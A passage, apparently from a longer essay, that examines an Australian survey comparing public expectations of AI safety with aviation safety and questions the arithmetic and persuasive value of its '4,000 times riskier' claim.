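Some researchers therefore give the public a number and a familiar comparison instead of a story. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Noetel writes that forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect, and compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

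Noetel's article does not state how many deaths the comparison assumes, but the number can be estimated by working backwards. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or 45 million over 75 years. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, that average requires a disaster that kills more than 2 billion people. A smaller disaster would shrink the ratio in proportion, and a chance of 12% would make it six times as large. The ratio compares a death rate counted over millions of flights with one based on opinions about something that has never happened.

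The survey also asked people to weigh stated probabilities. Eighty per cent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% chance in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This does not necessarily show that people overweight a described rare event. If a catastrophe killed everyone alive, a 1% chance of it would mean an average of about 80 million deaths, and refusing that risk whatever the benefit is defensible.

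The survey does not test whether such numbers change anyone's mind. Noetel does not report a group that answered without the comparison, or separate results for frequent and infrequent users. The answers also predate the break-in, since the researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). People who want AI to be as safe as flying may just mean that it should be very safe.

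Laboratory studies suggest another reason the image of daily crashes could fail. On the 2% estimate, there is a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe happens before 2100, so an Australian who hears of five crashes a day will most likely never see one. People in the label experiments gave some weight to a description that their experience contradicted, but they relied more on the experience. Spreading the risk over 75 years as a daily average encourages people to check it against their experience, whereas a quiet year does not appear to contradict a stated 2% chance by 2100.
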